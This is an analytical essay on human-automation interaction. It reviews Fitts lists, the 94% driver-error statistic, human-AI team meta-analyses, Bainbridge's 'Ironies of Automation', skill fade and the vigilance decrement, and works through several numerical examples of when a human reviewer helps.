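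Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. For example, a temperature controller may keep a reactor within half a degree of its set point all night, which no operator could do. If the sensor works loose and starts measuring the air in the room, the controller will respond to the wrong temperature just as consistently, but an operator may notice that the reading makes no sense. Comparing how well each controls temperature will not reveal this difference.

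In 1962 Fitts admitted that he had fallen into a trap by making the list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He also anticipated part of Jordan's argument. He wrote that if we fully understood how a person performs a function, we should be able to build a device to do the same, so our failure to build one only shows how much we do not know about psychology.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods later went further than Jordan. They argued that giving a task to a computer changes what the people around it do, and so creates new human strengths and weaknesses that nobody listed beforehand. De Winter and Dodou reply that an engineer still has to decide whether to automate a particular function, and that theories of complementarity rarely give an answer or a testable prediction. Their complaint is fair, because advice to make people and machines a good team is little help to an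 engineer who has to specify a valve.

Jordan wrote that machines had "no flexibility whatsoever", which is not true of recent AI systems. Part of his argument still holds as long as people and machines go wrong in different cases, because one can then catch some of the other's mistakes. This is so even if people are not better than machines at anything on average.

### Counting errors on the same task

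Machines have long been faster than people. Fitts and his colleagues cite a 1947 experiment in which researchers took pilots up blindfolded, disoriented them, then let them see the instruments and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, or 1.35 seconds if they could see the ground. An automatic pilot would have started much sooner.

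Machines have only recently overtaken people at work that takes thought. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which AI now outperforms experts. One is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In its makers' 2023 tests, specialists with doctoral-level knowledge scored 65% in their own fields and the best AI model scored 39%. By December 2024 a model had reached about 88%. Computers now routinely reason inductively, which Fitts and his colleagues said no machine could do, and most of the left-hand column of their list would need rewriting. Physical work is an exception. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 survey that Margondai and colleagues cite.

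People make more errors than machines at a large and growing number of well-defined tasks. But error rates from real workplaces can exaggerate the difference, because people and machines there seldom do the same work.

Suppose a bank clerk reads the amounts on handwritten cheques. Nine in ten are neat, and he misreads 1% of those. The rest are scrawls, and he misreads 10% of them. His overall error rate is 1.9%. The bank then buys a machine that misreads only 0.5% of the neat cheques, and sends the scrawls to the clerk. He reads as well as he did before, but his recorded error rate rises to 10% because he now sees only scrawls. The machine's is 0.5%, so he looks twenty times worse. On neat cheques, the only kind the machine has been tried on, it misreads half as many as he did.

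An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. A hundred copies of one machine will all misread the same cheques, while a hundred clerks will misread different ones. The best argument for machines is that every copy can easily be corrected at once, but every copy may also have the same fault until somebody finds it.

### The driver as "critical reason"

The most familiar evidence that people cause accidents is the figure that drivers are responsible for 94% of crashes on American roads. It comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they identified the event that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting over the centre line. They then chose one immediate reason for that event, called the "critical reason", and assigned it to a driver,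 a vehicle or the surroundings.

Santokh Singh summarised the results for NHTSA in 2015. Investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings in 2%, and could not determine it in the other 2%. Of the drivers' errors, 41% were failures to recognise something, often through inattention or distraction, and 33% were bad decisions such as driving too fast for the conditions. Singh warned that the critical reason is often just the last failure in a chain of events, and that readers should not take it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Many people, including officials at NHTSA, have nevertheless quoted the 94% figure as the share of crashes caused by human error.

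For example, a driver might edge out of a junction where an overgrown hedge hides traffic from the left, glance at her satnav for a second, and hit a speeding van. The investigator has to choose one critical reason, which will probably be her glance at the satnav. But the crash would also not have happened if the council had trimmed the hedge or the van had kept to the limit. The survey recorded other factors like these, but they are not part of the 94%.

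Investigators get a different picture when they can name several causes. In a study of Indiana crashes that John Treat and colleagues reported in 1979, human factors were probable causes in about 93% of the crashes that a specialist team examined, the surroundings in 34% and the vehicles in 13%. These add up to more than 100% because many crashes had more than one cause. Human factors were still by far the most common cause. But the surroundings, which seem almost irrelevant when investigators name only one cause, mattered in a third of crashes, and road engineers could do something about many of those.

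Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, this would not show that they are unreliable, because a share of crashes does not measure how many journeys ended safely. If drivers did all the driving and made a mistake only once a century, they could still account for 94% of crashes. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million vehicle miles, so errors bad enough to kill are very rare per mile. The 94% figure also does not show that a machine would do better. A machine would have failures of its own, so driverless cars have to be judged on their own crash records.

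*Behind Human Error*, by Woods, Dekker and their co-authors, makes the deeper objection that "human error" is often a label people apply in hindsight. Consider an operator on a night shift who silences an alarm that has already gone off falsely twenty times that week. If the alarm is false again, nobody will call his action an error. If it is real, investigators will report that he ignored a warning, even though he did the same thing for the same reasons. Because they know the alarm was real, they can easily forget that he didn't know this when he silenced it.

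Calling the operator's action an error may also end the inquiry too soon. Somebody chose the alarm's threshold, and somebody else kept it after the first dozen false warnings. If the company replaces the operator with a device that responds to every alarm, the device will shut the plant down needlessly twenty times a week. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* (2021), a review in the journal *Ergonomics*, describes how researchers have moved from studying a person and a machine towards studying whole systems of people, equipment and organisations. Some of them now doubt that methods built around human error are much use in practice.

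That conclusion goes too far if it means that people never make mistakes. In about 7% of the cases that NHTSA's investigators assigned to drivers, the driver was not performing at all, usually because he had fallen asleep. We do not need hindsight to see that this is dangerous. The wider system may explain why a lorry driver was tired enough to fall asleep, but he was still unreliable once he did.

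The evidence from accidents therefore supports the conclusion that a driver could have prevented most crashes by acting differently, so there is a lot to gain from better driving, whether by people or machines. This is a more modest claim than the one people usually draw from the evidence.

### Adding a person to a machine

A designer who already has a good machine wants to know what happens if a person is added. Experiments with AI provide the most direct evidence, because researchers can test people alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same task.

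Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of such experiments that used generative AI, which produces text and images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, following a plan that the researchers had published in advance. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had found 1,955 results in 420 papers.

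The experiments measured such different things as speed, accuracy and the quality of writing. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistic called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average of group A − average of group B) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. A g of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

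People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If people alone averaged 60 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 10, people with AI would average about 65.

Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, the combination of people and AI did worse than whichever was better alone, with a g of −0.35 (from −0.52 to −0.18). A combination can do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, for example if people score 60, the AI scores 72 and the two together score 68.

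The shortfall holds up fairly well. It shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 that had tested the AI alone. Part of it may come from the method, since choosing the higher of two measured scores tends to favor the one that had better luck. This should matter little in large experiments or where one side is clearly ahead. The results also vary enormously. Over 90% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

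In some of the experiments behind the −0.35, the person was better than the AI, and the shortfall there means that the AI made the person worse. The figure therefore can't be read as the damage that people do to machines. An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, from 2024, covered 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a similar overall shortfall of −0.23. As Margondai and colleagues point out, the sign depended on which partner was better. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, but beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better alone.

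The figure of −0.54 is the best evidence for the weak-link claim in any of its forms. It measures how performance changes when a person is added to a good machine, and the change is for the worse. If the pattern holds for newer systems, adding a person will worsen performance on each new task where AI overtakes people.

In one trial, doctors who could consult the AI model GPT-4 got a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%, yet the doctors gained almost nothing from consulting it. People can also trust AI too much. When researchers gave radiologists wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, the radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%.

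How people and AI share the work also seems to matter. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, as Jordan would have expected. Vaccaro and colleagues only hypothesize that dividing the task helped, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

These experiments also differ from work in a control room. A typical experiment gives people a few dozen problems and averages their scores. A good automatic plant may run for months between serious failures, so an experiment of that kind would include almost none of the rare events the operator is there to handle. A person who spoils a few ordinary decisions but prevents one explosion would look like a liability in the averages. Finding out whether operators do prevent such accidents requires records of emergencies.

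### When a reviewer helps

Some arithmetic makes it clearer when a person will improve a machine's results. Suppose a machine makes decisions and a person reviews each one. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils by changing them. The error rate after review is:

e × (1 − c) + f × (1 − e)

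The reviewer helps only if he corrects more answers than he spoils, which means c × e must be greater than f × (1 − e).

A machine that is wrong 5% of the time gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and 950 right. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors removes 25 of them. If he also changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, he adds 47.5 errors, and the error rate rises from 5% to 7.25%. If he changes only 2% of them, he adds 19 errors, and the rate falls from 5% to 4.4%.

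A reviewer who corrects half of a machine's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones has some skill, since he is ten times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. But if the machine gives nineteen right answers for every wrong one, he still introduces more errors than he removes. To improve the results, he would have to be more than nineteen times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and that threshold rises as the machine becomes more accurate.

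| Machine's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to change a wrong answer than a right one | Most right answers he can spoil if he corrects half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% |

The reviewer who brought errors down from 5% to 4.4% would therefore become the weak link if the company bought a better machine, even if he did his job as well as before. With a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, he would correct 5 errors in every 1,000 decisions and add about 20, raising the error rate to nearly 2.5%.

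Rather than remove the reviewer, the company could show him fewer decisions. Suppose the machine that is wrong 5% of the time can mark the 100 least certain decisions in each 1,000, and that these include 30 of its 50 errors. Even the reviewer who spoils 5% of right answers would correct 15 errors and spoil only 3.5 of the 70 right answers he sees. The error rate would fall to 3.85%, whereas he raised it to 7.25% when he reviewed everything. This depends on the machine's ability to flag its likely errors, and the 20 errors it did not mark would go uncorrected.

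The same inequality applies when a machine checks a person, as Fitts and his colleagues recommended. A device that stops a controller from putting two aircraft in the same block of airspace follows a precise rule, while a person reviewing a machine's diagnosis has no such rule. If the device has accurate information, it will catch nearly all errors of that kind and block almost no correct decisions, so it can help even a controller who rarely makes such errors.

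So far every error has counted the same, but some are much worse than others. The reviewer who raised the error rate to 7.25% prevented 25 errors and caused 47.5. He is still worth having if each error he prevents would have done more than 1.9 times as much harm as each one he causes. If an operator's needless interventions cause a shutdown at worst, the fire that a useful intervention prevents could have done hundreds of times as much harm.

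## Bainbridge's argument, premise by premise

An operator can prevent that fire only if he still knows what to do when it threatens. In *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper in the journal *Automatica*, Bainbridge explains how automation may take this ability away. She calls a situation ironic when its result is the direct opposite of what people might expect. Her main example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

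Later writers often drop Bainbridge's "may". *The ironies of human factors* says the operator's contribution "would be" more crucial. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper about overseeing AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, turns the irony into a general rule that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness degrade. A single highly automated plant whose operators kept their skills and awareness would refute that rule, but not Bainbridge's more cautious claim.

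She does not number the steps of her argument, but they come to this:

1. Designers may want to remove operators as unreliable, but designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. (Empirical)
2. A designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves him the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. (True almost by definition)
3. Those tasks consist mainly of monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. (Empirical)
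4. A takeover requires manual skill, long-term knowledge of the process and a current picture of what it is doing. (Empirical)
5. People gain and keep all three by running the process. (Empirical)
6. When a machine runs the process, the operator does not. (True by definition)
7. Abnormal conditions demand more skill than normal ones. (Empirical)
8. Therefore, unless the operator gets practice in some other way, automation leaves him less able to do tasks that demand more of him. (Follows logically from 2 to 7)

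This conclusion doesn't depend on designer error, which Bainbridge raises separately in reply to engineers who think that removing the operator removes human error. The "unless" matters because an operator who practises often enough on a good simulator may lose very little, and Bainbridge spends much of the paper on ways to provide such practice.

### Designers' errors and the tasks they leave

Bainbridge gives no figures for designer error. She says people who had collected them were reluctant to publish them, because some types of error get reported more readily than others and investigators may disagree about where an error began.

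*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), which Bainbridge cites elsewhere, contains a good example. It describes the crash of a Swift Aire twin-engine propeller airliner that took off from Los Angeles in March 1979. If an engine lost power during take-off, an automatic device would feather its propeller (turn the blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag). The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine in the confusion. A hose in its sensing mechanism broke, and it feathered the right propeller although that engine was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, with loss of life. Investigators learned that false feathering was not unusual on this type of aircraft.

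A supporter of the weak-link claim could correctly point out that the crew still had a good engine and turned it off, but they faced this choice only because a device meant to prevent their error had failed. The crash does not show that designers err as often as operators. Unlike operators in an emergency, designers have time to test their work.

Bainbridge argues that automation can leave the operator with an "arbitrary collection" of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting. For example, a designer might automate a reactor's feed, heating and cooling but find no sensor that detects foam. The operator then has to check for foam through a small window every hour, answer the alarms, and restart the reactor after cleaning, although nobody chose these tasks for how well they suit a person or fit together.

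Bainbridge's claim about difficulty is mainly about taking over from the automation. If the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong already, so the usual actions may not work. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. Margondai and colleagues summarise her as saying that automation leaves people the hardest tasks, but some tasks that are hard to automate, such as recognising foam, are easy for almost anyone.

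This is often but not always true, because the skill a takeover demands depends on what has failed. If a controller loses its power supply while the reactor is running steadily, the operator may only have to leave the valve where it is until somebody replaces a fuse.

### An example of lost timing

Bainbridge warns that a formerly experienced operator may make the process oscillate when he takes over, because gain and timing are the parts of manual skill that deteriorate most without use. An example with invented numbers shows how bad timing can do this.

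Suppose a reactor is 10 degrees too hot, and its thermometer shows the temperature of a minute ago. Once a minute the operator makes a correction equal to some fraction g of the error he reads. If e(t) is the true error at minute t, then:

e(t+1) = e(t) − g × e(t−1)

The error has been 10 degrees for the first two minutes. The table compares two operators who follow this rule with a third who allows for the delay by remembering the correction he has just made and not repeating it while the thermometer catches up.

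| Minute | Allows for the delay, full correction | Ignores the delay, g = 0.25 | Ignores the delay, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.1 | −10 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.6 | 10 |

With g = 1, the operator's first correction brings the reactor to its target at minute 2. But his thermometer still reads 10 degrees too high, so he cools the reactor again and it falls to 10 degrees below target. The temperature keeps swinging between 10 degrees above target and 10 degrees below it indefinitely. With any g above 1, the swings would grow.

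A full correction works perfectly for an operator who allows for the delay, so the size of the correction is only part of the problem. A cautious operator with g = 0.25 can manage without good timing, but he takes several minutes to do what a skilled operator does in a single step, and in an emergency he may not have that long.

The swings also make the fault harder to diagnose. Bainbridge points out that the operator cannot easily tell whether the process has a fault or he has misjudged his own action. He then has to correct his earlier corrections, which gives him more work when he has the least time to spare.

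Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, describes a similar case on a cruise ship, which he helped investigate for the US National Transportation Safety Board. The captain and his deputy had switched on an automatic navigation system with a setting for the wrong sea conditions, and the ship began to wander from side to side. To silence the alarms, they raised the system's steering limit, which made the wandering worse. About 17 minutes after switching the system on, they handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns became much larger, so he took the wheel. His corrections produced bigger and bigger swings until the ship leaned 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people on board, 298 were hurt.

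Strauch thinks that the mate's actions followed Bainbridge's prediction almost precisely. The swings fit it, but nothing in Strauch's account shows that the mate had once steered better and lost the skill through lack of use. The mate clearly lacked information about the settings his superiors had chosen. The investigators blamed those settings, the captains' failure to steady the ship before they left, and poor training on the system. The accident is therefore better evidence that a person taking over needs up-to-date information about the system than that manual skill fades.

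The studies Bainbridge cites on manual skill compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They show that practice makes a difference, but not that an experienced operator who stops practising becomes like a beginner again. She gives no source for her claim that physical skills deteriorate without use, so this premise has to rest on later measurements.

### What the operator knows

Bainbridge argues that the operator's knowledge of the process suffers in two ways. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and she asks readers to think of a school subject they once passed an exam in and have not thought about since. People also develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it, and will remember less.

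The operator's current picture of the system differs from manual skill and long-term knowledge because it concerns only today. Bainbridge observes that an experienced operator remembers the conclusions he has drawn from the readings, such as which tank will fill first and what he means to do about it, rather than the readings themselves. An operator who has only been watching has drawn fewer of these conclusions, so if he must act at once, he has very little information to go on. Later researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have not been controlling a system know less about what it is doing and recover more slowly when it fails.

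An operator who practiced on a simulator last month still has to learn what the system is doing today. Even an operator with perfect skills needs time to find out what has been happening, so a company could solve skill fade completely and still have slow takeovers.

Bainbridge also notes that an automatic controller may hide a failure from the operator by compensating for it. For example, if deposits slowly block a reactor's cooling pipe, the controller opens the valve a little further each day and the temperature stays normal. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can't compensate any further, and the temperature starts to rise. An operator controlling the valve by hand would have noticed weeks earlier that the reactor needed more and more water.

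Calling a more senior person does not necessarily help either, since a supervisor who has not practised will be no better at taking over. In 2010 a pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in a control centre in Canada. As Strauch relates, the operators thought the alarms came from a harmless break in the flow of oil inside the pipe, and their supervisors agreed. For more than 17 hours nobody there realised the pipe had broken, and they twice ran the pumps, which pushed more oil out of the broken pipe. More than 800,000 gallons escaped.

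Bainbridge's most far-reaching warning is about the next generation of operators. In 1983 former manual operators were monitoring many of the new automatic plants, and she reports a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, a plant's good record in the years after automation may be misleading. Suppose a plant automates in 1980, when most of its operators have run it by hand for fifteen years. Their skills may fade somewhat, but even if they handle every failure well until they retire in 2000, their record does not show that their successors, who may never learn those skills, will do the same.

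*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises the same concern about AI, warning that people who use agents for a task may never learn the basic skills they need to develop expertise in it, even though they need those skills to step in when the agent fails.

### Why the best systems may need the most training

Operators get plenty of practice in their normal work when alarms go off throughout the day, but almost none when the automatic system rarely needs intervention. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which she calls "perhaps the final irony".

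This makes sense if she means the training it would take to keep operators good at takeovers, but that training may not be worth its cost. Suppose a bungled takeover costs $10 million, and training reduces the chance of bungling one from 50% to 10%. The training then saves an average of $400,000 a year at a plant that needs a takeover once in ten years, but only $4,000 a year at a plant that needs one once in a thousand years. The operators of the more reliable plant are probably more out of practice, but their employer has less reason to train them, unless a bungled takeover there would cost far more.

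Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Operators of a machine that often fails expect trouble and become good at handling it, while operators of one that almost never fails have little to handle. A machine in between may seem reliable enough that nobody is ready when it fails. Wiener and Curry offered this only as a plausible guess, but it is compatible with Bainbridge's view. Operators may be least prepared for the failures of the most reliable machine, even if a less reliable one causes more accidents because it fails more often.

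### Checking a better decision-maker

Bainbridge also argues that even an operator who has lost no skill can be given an impossible task. A company lets a computer make certain decisions because it makes them better than people do, then asks the operator to make sure the computer is working properly.

If someone can write out the complete rules for a decision, a computer can apply them faster and more exactly than a person, and take more quantities into account. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following the rules, because he would have to do the same calculations at the same speed. He can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, his judgement of the result may not be good enough either, so he has no obvious reason to trust himself when his answer differs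 from the computer's.

This reasoning is valid if checking a decision is as hard as making it, but checking is often much easier. A computer might search for hours to find a timetable in which no two trains need the same platform at once. A clerk who could never have found it can confirm that it works by reading down the list for each platform. An operator may also have information the computer lacks, for instance that a fitter has just disconnected one of its sensors.

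The clerk has all afternoon, but an operator may have only seconds and may not know what a correct result looks like. In a batch process, for example, the temperature should rise and fall along a planned course, so an operator cannot judge a reading of 80 degrees without knowing what the temperature should be at that minute. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest for fast decisions whose results are hard to judge, and we would need evidence to know how many real decisions are like that.

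Governments still rely on people to check computers. Margondai and colleagues cite Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can give a false sense of security and make flawed systems look legitimate.

### Boredom, responsibility and status

Even an operator who is able to do the job may not want it. An operator who lacks the skill to take over has what Bainbridge describes as one of the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire or maintain the qualities that the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She does not say why, and they may have been bored or wanted the practice, but she takes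 the case to show how important skill is to people.

Deskilled operators may also demand high pay to preserve some of their status, so the company may end up paying skilled rates for work it has made unskilled.

These concerns bring her closest to Vonnegut, whose displaced machinists also miss being good at something. But Bainbridge raises them for practical reasons, writing that stress leads to errors and that poor health and low job satisfaction lead to absenteeism and other costs.

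Her evidence on health is a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues, which looked for correlations between types of control system and how operators said they felt. Operators reported less stress and better health where the process was complex, its information was coherent and it was easy to control, and more stress where the process changed fast. These correlations do not show whether the plants made operators healthier or whether healthier people got jobs at the better plants. Nor do they favour manual control as such, because a process counted as easy to control whether a person or a good automatic system controlled it.

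### Her debts, and what she does not claim

Bainbridge opens the paper with a passage by Bibby and colleagues from 1975, who pointed out that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. They drew the "paradoxical conclusion" that automated systems are still systems of people and machines. Bainbridge's argument applies to only some of those tasks. A fitter who maintains an automatic plant gets practice every week, and nothing she says suggests that his skill will fade.

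She owes more to Wiener and Curry, who had warned about the temptation to automate human error out of the cockpit. She cites them for the point that dividing tasks by the Fitts list is no longer enough, and for examples of people making the same kinds of errors when setting up automatic equipment as when working by hand. In one case, a crew south of the equator entered a northern latitude into their navigation computer. Nobody noticed until after take-off, and they had to turn back because the system could not be reset in the air.

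Wiener and Curry also complained that autopilots fail too "gracefully". A Boeing 707's autopilot disengaged so unobtrusively over the Atlantic that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge cites them when she argues that automatic systems should fail obviously.

They were more cautious than Bainbridge about skill fade. They knew of no accident blamed on lost flying skill, and they treated the speed of the loss as an open question. But pilot trainers had told them of noticeable losses among copilots who used automatic equipment a lot. One training manager had seen good copilots become passive after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these copilots moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, the airline had to double part of their training.

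Apart from the story about the night shift, Bainbridge's evidence comes from earlier publications, including two of her own, and some of her most important statements have no source. This is normal for a short paper meant to point out a problem, but it means that the number of later writers who agree with her is not itself evidence. According to Strauch, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited her paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's. He suggests that she reached more readers partly because she wrote about automation in general, while they wrote about aircraft.

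Bainbridge accepts that automation can help. She reports an experiment in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a realistic cockpit, where they had many other things to do. She also thinks some failures happen so fast that only a machine can deal with them. She concludes that automating a process does not necessarily remove its difficulties, and that solving them may take more technical ingenuity than ordinary automation does.

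Bainbridge assumes that automated systems will continue to have human operators. She argues that some tasks will never be worth the cost of automating and that the public will not accept dangerous systems with nobody in them. Wiener and Curry likewise assumed that an airliner without a crew would be socially and politically unacceptable for the foreseeable future. These are forecasts about costs and public opinion, and her argument does not hold where they turn out to be wrong.

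### How far the ironies persist

Nearly thirty years after Bainbridge's paper, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues looked for its ironies in three fields that depend heavily on technology (*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, 2012). They concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. They also found a new one in cloud computing, which lets companies rent computing power over the internet. Cloud computing is so cheap that developers can bypass their company's procedures, which may make the systems they build less dependable. The study relied on published or reported cases, and Baxter and colleagues acknowledged that this made it difficult to say how widespread the problems were.

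Strauch's evidence has the same limitation because he draws mainly on accidents. Investigators are much less likely to write a long report about an operator who took over and corrected the problem.

Strauch adds other ironies, including that automation can conceal an operator's weaknesses. In 1994 a small airliner crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio, under a captain who had twice failed flight tests before passing them. He usually let the autopilot fly when he had to rely on his instruments, but on this aircraft he still had to control the speed himself. In cloud and light snow, he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. He had struggled with such approaches from the start, so this was not skill fade. The autopilot had made it easier for him to keep flying without improving.

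Designers also provide more functions than operators have time to learn. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that in many cases pilots learned to use the automation during ordinary flights, teaching themselves without supervision. They could therefore be fully qualified to fly an aircraft without understanding everything it did.

Generative AI may be spreading the same pattern to offices. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research that found that people who use it move from producing work to evaluating and verifying its output. This fits Bainbridge's description of the tasks left to people, but it does not prove that people do those tasks badly.

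Strauch expects the ironies to remain until someone can build a system free of unforeseen faults, but he also reports that accidents have become rarer. Two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge wrote, whereas the country's most recent fatal airline jet crash at the time of Strauch's writing had been in 2013.

Bainbridge could still be right even if automation reduces accidents. Suppose an airline's pilots have to take over in an emergency 100 times a year and bungle 10% of the takeovers, causing ten accidents. Better automation then cuts the number of takeovers to 10 a year, but the pilots are so out of practice that they bungle 30% of them. The airline now has three accidents a year instead of ten, although its pilots are three times as likely to fail in a takeover. To test her argument, we would need to know whether the share of takeovers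 that go wrong rises as automation spreads.

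## Why monitoring a reliable machine is hard

An operator may not notice that he needs to take over from the machine, and Bainbridge thought this very likely. Citing research that began with wartime radar operators, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm must do it, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Companies had tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down the readings, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

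Monitoring can fail in several ways that people often confuse. Suppose an operator is in charge of an automatic reactor at night. After an hour of staring at a pressure trace, he may look straight at a brief dip and not notice it, because his attention has declined. On another night he is wide awake but does his paperwork instead of watching, because the controller has not gone wrong for eight months. Psychologists call this second failure complacency.

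An operator shows automation bias when he believes a diagnostic computer's report that a pressure sensor is faulty, even though a second gauge shows the same high pressure. He also shows it if he dismisses both gauges because no alarm has sounded. In the out-of-the-loop problem, he may notice the trouble at once but need ten minutes to work out what the controller has been doing to the valves. Rest might help an operator who has stared at the trace for too long, but not one who trusts the computer's diagnosis.

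### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He imitated the sweep of a radar screen with what became known as the clock test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report it. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

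Detection dropped steeply after about half an hour and stayed low for the rest of the watch. People who took a break recovered completely. Mackworth also told some watchers to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. Others had to listen for a telephone while they watched, which made them worse overall. When it rang after an hour, with a message encouraging them to try harder, they improved sharply.

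In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, and they count the telephone call as an interruption. They describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. According to Noyes, Mackworth's watchers also did better with shorter working periods, feedback on their performance and, in the short term, amphetamines.

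Psychologists still disagree about what declines. A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling a signal from an ordinary movement, or he may see as well as before but want to be surer before he speaks. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by also counting false reports. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, as

d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of non-signals reported)

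where z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. The invented figures below show how three watchers could start with the same performance and end up missing the same number of signals for different reasons.

| Watcher | Signals reported | Non-signals reported | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Later, if more cautious | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
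| Later, if less able to tell them apart | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Later, if he looks away 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 |

An employer could reduce watchers' caution, for instance by making it clear that nobody will get in trouble for a false report, but that would not help a watcher whose sensitivity has fallen. The change in the last row is hard for researchers to identify because somebody who sometimes stops looking reports fewer signals and makes fewer false reports, which resembles a mixture of the other two changes.

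In 1963 one pair of researchers attributed the decline to caution and another pair attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. Later experiments have supported both explanations. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies that tried to separate these two causes from a third, lapses of attention. One study found evidence of all three, but later ones using the same approach found reliable evidence only for caution and lapses of attention. If that is right, tired watchers can still see the signal, which makes the decline look less like a fixed limit of the human eye and brain.

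The clock test may be duller than any control room, where colleagues, telephone calls and samples to send to the laboratory could interrupt an operator often enough to keep him alert. But the decline also appears with busier displays. In a simulated air traffic control task, 52 people watched a screen with sixteen targets for two hours, and they took longer and longer to respond to changes.

Signals were also more common in the clock test than in a control room, which made them easier to detect. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which between 2% and 36% of trials contained a target. People reported a smaller share of the targets when targets were rarer. A serious fault in a good plant may be thousands of times rarer than a skip of Mackworth's pointer.

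### Complacency towards a steady machine

Giving the operator more to do may relieve the boredom, but it also gives him a reason to look elsewhere. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults worked at a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level. An automatic system did the third task, monitoring four meters and correcting any that drifted from the middle. When it missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

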